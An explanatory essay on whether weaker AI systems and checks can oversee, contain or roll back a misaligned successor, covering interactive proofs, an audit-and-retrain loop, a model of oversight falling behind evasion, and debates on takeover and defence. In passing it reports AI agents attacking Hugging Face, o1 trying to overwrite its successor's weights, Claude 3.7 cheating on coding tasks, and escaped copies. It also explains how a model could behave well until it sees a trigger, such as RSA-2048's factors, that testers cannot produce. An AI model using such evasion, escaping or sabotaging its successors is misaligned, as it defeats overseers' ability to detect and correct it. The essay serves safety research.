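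The same idea works for calculations that are far too long for the verifier. Suppose a formula has 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, and the prover claims to know the sum of its values over all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. The verifier can only evaluate the formula for one set of inputs at a time. A formula with two inputs, x + 2y + 3xy, shows how the verifier can still catch a lie. Its four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the true sum is 9, but the prover claims 10.

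1. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, leaving x as an unknown. The true answer is 5x + 2, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 9. To support the claim of 10, the prover has to lie again, and answers 6x + 2.
2. The verifier picks a random value, x = 4. By the prover's last answer, the sum over y should now be 26. The verifier asks for the formula at x = 4 with y left unknown. The true answer, 14y + 4, gives a sum of 22, so the prover answers 18y + 4.
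3. The verifier picks y = 5. The prover's answer gives 94. The verifier works out the formula itself, gets 74, and rejects the claim.

The verifier misses a lie only if the false line crosses the true one at the value the verifier picks, which is very unlikely when it picks from a billion billion values. With 100 inputs, the verifier asks 100 questions and works out the formula once. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the solution takes. One such problem is deciding whether a player has a forced win in a board game of limited length.

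### What remains when the successor does not answer

Both methods need a precise claim, such as "C is the product of A and B." The claim "This change decides correctly which customers to trust" is imprecise because nobody has defined "correctly." "No copy of the successor is running anywhere" is clear enough, but the predecessor cannot list all the machines it covers. Without an exact test, a weak checker may do little better than guessing on hard problems, as in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues.

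An interactive proof also works only if the prover answers. While staff still control the successor, they can treat silence as a failed test and discard the work, but a copy on a rented server can stay silent without consequence. Freivalds' test needs only A, B and C, so it works without answers from the successor, as does Wheeler's compiler check. A weaker model therefore keeps some of the advantage of checking over doing when it cleans up the successor's work, but almost none when it tries to contain the successor.

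A developer could keep more of the successor's work after a rollback by requiring, from the start, a machine-checkable proof with every change the successor makes. After the rollback, the predecessor could check those proofs again. Somebody would still have to decide what each proof should cover. For example, a proof that the nightly backup never crashes would not show that it skips a database table.

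### Catch the fault, rewind and try again

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a plan that relies on trial and error rather than proofs. It uses several largely independent tests to catch the errors, as bumpers keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. The author says the opinions are his own, but that the idea has already motivated major parts of Anthropic's safety research.

The developer starts with a model fresh from pretraining and trains it to be helpful, harmless and honest. At several points staff audit it in many ways at once, for example by examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause in the training logs and data, rewind the training as far as needed, change whatever seems to be at fault, and train again. They repeat this until the audits find nothing, or until the same failure keeps coming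 back and they need a new plan. If they find a problem while monitoring the model after release, they may return to diagnosis. Anthropic did a small version of this with Claude 3.7. It tested partly trained versions, found the model cheating on coding tasks, and partly fixed the problem by changing the training.

The plan is meant for models at about the level of a human expert. To get past half a dozen good tests, such a model would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and its internal workings, and tell real opportunities from staged ones, all while people spot-checked its work. The essay's author expects that no model at this level could do all of this at once, but he does not think that is guaranteed.

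The attack on Hugging Face partly supports him, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. OpenAI failed at the next stage, when it let the tests continue despite warning signs.

Repeating the loop carries a risk of its own, because the developer discards every model that fails and stops at the first one that passes. Let a be the chance that a round of training produces an aligned model, and m the chance that a misaligned model passes every test. If aligned models always pass, the chance that the model that finally passes is misaligned is

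(1 − a)m / (a + (1 − a)m)

Suppose each test misses 30% of misaligned models and the misses are independent. Then m is 9% with two tests and 0.07% with six:

| Chance that a round produces an aligned model | Chance that the passing model is misaligned, with two tests | With six tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 45% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 90% | 7% |

In the bottom row, a developer with six tests would go through about 93 rounds on average before any model passed. So if many models fail before one passes, that is a reason to distrust the one that passes.

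The table covers only the chance that a faulty model passes the tests by luck. Staff also change the training in response to the tests, and some changes may teach a model to pass a test without removing the fault. According to the essay, a developer with excellent versions of all the tests could plausibly repeat this loop thousands of times without weakening them much, but with only two or three tests, the process could fail after a handful of rounds.

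An easy check can also help a misaligned successor avoid detection. The essay mentions a problem that researcher Paul Christiano raised about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. A misaligned model could behave well until somebody shows it the factors. It could confirm them with a single multiplication, but testers cannot produce them, so no test would show what the model would do after seeing them.

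The author also acknowledges a limit to his approach. It depends on developers being able to align a model with existing methods and to notice when they have failed. He writes that these assumptions "are likely to start to fail" for systems that are substantially superhuman at reasoning. They might find ways past the tests that no human tester had thought of. He hopes that by then trustworthy human-level systems will be doing much of the safety research. Those weaker systems would then have to help oversee substantially superhuman successors.

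### When oversight falls behind for good

Whether those human-level systems can keep up depends on how fast oversight improves compared with the things that defeat it. EleutherAI, an AI research group, has built a mathematical model of this race. It divides the AI labour that goes into building new AI into two kinds. Cooperative work tends to make later systems easier to oversee and correct, and uncooperative work tends to make them harder. The model tracks these quantities:

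- The uncooperative share of AI labour starts at 5%.
- Leakage is the share of cooperative work that produces uncooperative systems by accident, and EleutherAI puts it at about 6%.
- Self-propagation is how well uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work. The central assumption is that they do equally well.
- The fixed share is the part of all misbehaviour that developers can both detect and correct, initially about 28%.
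- Evasion reduces the fixed share. EleutherAI assumes that a unit of uncooperative labour adds twice as much to evasion as a unit of cooperative labour adds to monitoring.

A stripped-down version shows how these fit together. Leave out human labour and the work that filters throw away, and let q be the uncooperative share, k the leakage and f the fixed share. Then each generation of AI passes on roughly

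next share = (1 − f) × (k(1 − q) + q)

If f stayed constant and k were 6.2%, the uncooperative share would settle at these levels:

| Share of misbehaviour that developers fix | Where the uncooperative share settles |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 28% | 14% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 0% | 100% |

In the full model, f falls over time because uncooperative systems work to evade detection and a growing automated workforce gets harder to watch, even when none of its systems are hiding anything. With EleutherAI's central settings, f falls to about 19% and the uncooperative share settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high risk, and in the central path the share passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI labour overtakes human labour.

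A developer that falls behind can't recover once it loses the tools it would need to catch up. If all AI labour became uncooperative, no cooperative AI would be left to build monitors, and human effort would be a shrinking part of the total. The share of faults that get fixed would fall towards zero, and the uncooperative share of labour would stay near 100%. EleutherAI calls this a stable loss of control. In its model, correcting known faults more slowly than the central estimate is enough to cause it.

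The starting share of uncooperative systems matters much less, because with the central settings it ends up at the same level wherever it begins. A rollback that removed every uncooperative system but changed nothing else would therefore only delay the problem. To keep the share under 10%, developers would have to do about three times as much monitoring or correct known faults about six times as fast. Faster correction alone can't bring the share much below 8%, because developers can't correct faults they haven't noticed. EleutherAI also suggests using older, better-proven systems to develop new AI, which would put predecessors to use before anything has gone wrong.

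These numbers are very uncertain. The model counts all misbehaviour as self-propagating, though most of today's is not. If only a tenth of misbehaviour were self-propagating, the uncooperative share would be about 1.5%. EleutherAI has no strong reason for choosing its two-to-one figure for evasion, and says it could not rule out ten to one. It also trusts the model less once the uncooperative share passes 10%, because the two kinds of system might then start to fight each other directly.

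In the model, a good record is also weak evidence that things will end well. For every simulated future that ended well, EleutherAI found another that ended badly, even though the rates of misbehaviour that developers observed in the two stayed within two percentage points of each other. A developer waiting for an obvious sign that it should roll back might not get one.

### Too smart to trust

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think people would lose this race. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They compare fighting it to playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. You can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves.

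*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an AI able to solve the alignment of superintelligence would be too smart and too dangerous to trust, as quoted in a critical reply, *If anyone builds it everyone will plausibly be fine*. The book also predicts that a human-level AI would be as stuck on the problem as human researchers are. For a rollback, this would mean that any predecessor strong enough to help is as suspect as the successor.

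The book's online supplement is slightly less absolute. In *Resources for Chapter 6*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "a dicey affair" to try to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs. But they doubt that developers will get a clear signal to turn back. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they compare the present situation to that of alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury is the cause. The loop in *Putting up Bumpers* depends on finding the cause of a problem, at least approximately. Yudkowsky and Soares's examples of warnings that developers have already had include a version of OpenAI's o1 that tried to overwrite its successor's weights. A predecessor that behaved this way would oppose its successor, but staff could hardly rely on its reports.

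Defenders of nested oversight accept that people couldn't supervise a superintelligence, but argue that a slightly weaker superintelligence would do it instead. People would only have to align the first system in the chain, which wouldn't need to be much smarter than they are.

This weakens the dilemma, because the first AI only has to align the model one step above it, not a superintelligence. But it works only if trustworthiness passes from each model to the next, and the experiments on weaker models as teachers have not shown that it does.

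### The second-strongest AI

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that defenders with the weaker AI could hold out. His essay, which Kokotajlo (2025) reprinted for discussion in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, responds to the scenario *AI 2027*. In the scenario's darker ending, the leading AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the attacker almost godlike technology while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters and sensors in buildings.

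His estimate for disease shows how modest measures could combine to stop a virus without the defenders having to outthink whoever designed it. Better air in buildings might cut transmission to a quarter, immediate warnings to infected people might cut it to a third of that, and a stronger immune response might reduce it by another factor of 1.5. Together, these would divide transmission by 18. Someone with measles can infect up to about 18 others in a population without immunity, so even measles would stop spreading.

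Buterin also thinks software security will eventually favour the defender, because a developer can run the same bug-finding tools as an attacker before releasing the code, or prove that the code is correct. He expects some bugs to survive because human intentions are hard to specify, the same difficulty that limits Freivalds' test. To protect people from a superhumanly persuasive AI, he wants them to have a slightly weaker AI that analyses the stronger one's messages.

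He sets three conditions: the leading AI must not control every security force, be able to hack everyone's defences at once, or dominate public information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. He suggests that a good chance of an attack partly failing might be enough to deter it, though he doesn't promise that the defenders would win outright.

Kokotajlo doubts that the second-strongest AI would be close enough behind the strongest, or that it would be on the right side. He thinks a six-month lag would probably be too much, and expects the leading companies to merge with their rivals or squeeze them out. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might advance, replies that six months seems fine when it takes years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover.

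The researcher Abram Demski raises a different problem. In the scenario, the best AIs are all on the same side, so the misaligned systems would be the ones developing the defences and could quietly do that work badly. Davidson suggests having human experts draw up their own list of promising defences and comparing it with the AI's. An excellent idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubts that people would agree on what the omission meant.

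Yudkowsky, who said he had not read Buterin's essay, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before one was needed. His point also applies to rollbacks, because an earlier model that could correct its successor can't help if nobody has prepared it.

How fast the leader pulls away also matters. Buterin explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratio between them stays the same. If growth itself speeds up, the ratio widens, and in the worst case a single breakthrough lets whoever finds it take over. A six-month lead means being 2.8 times as capable when capability doubles every four months, but eight times as capable when it doubles every two months. A developer that has rolled back is better placed here than Buterin's defenders, because it can stop training the successor. An escaped copy that can't improve itself will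 stay at the same level while the defenders catch up.

### Where they really part

Much of the disagreement is about how early the developer finds the fault. *Putting up Bumpers* assumes that staff can detect a dangerous model before it does harm they cannot undo, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect the warnings to be too unclear to act on. If staff find the fault during training, they can retrain or discard the model, and the predecessor may have nothing to contain or clean up. If they find it after the successor has worked for nine days, the predecessor needs defences built beforehand, just as Buterin's filters have to be in the buildings before the virus arrives.

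The proposals also require different amounts of cooperation from the successor. An interactive proof requires the successor to answer questions, and the loop in *Putting up Bumpers* requires it to stay where staff can audit and retrain it. Buterin's filters require no cooperation, so they are more relevant to a copy that has escaped, but they protect its possible victims without removing the copy. Kokotajlo agrees that protection is better where feasible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't put everyone in body armour.

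Researchers also disagree about whether capability has limits that matter. Each round of Freivalds' test has at least an even chance of catching a wrong matrix product, however intelligent the system that produced it. In the counting game that Engels and colleagues used, a cleverer opponent has no advantage over a player with the perfect strategy. Buterin thinks much of defence could become like this. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to win by moves that nobody predicted, and Demski thinks its method would probably be better than any specific plan people could imagine.

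An exact check protects the developer only if it covers everything the successor could do. Freivalds' test covers every possible error in C. A list of permitted addresses covers one server's connections, if the successor cannot change the list. No such check covers all the computers an escaped copy might reach.
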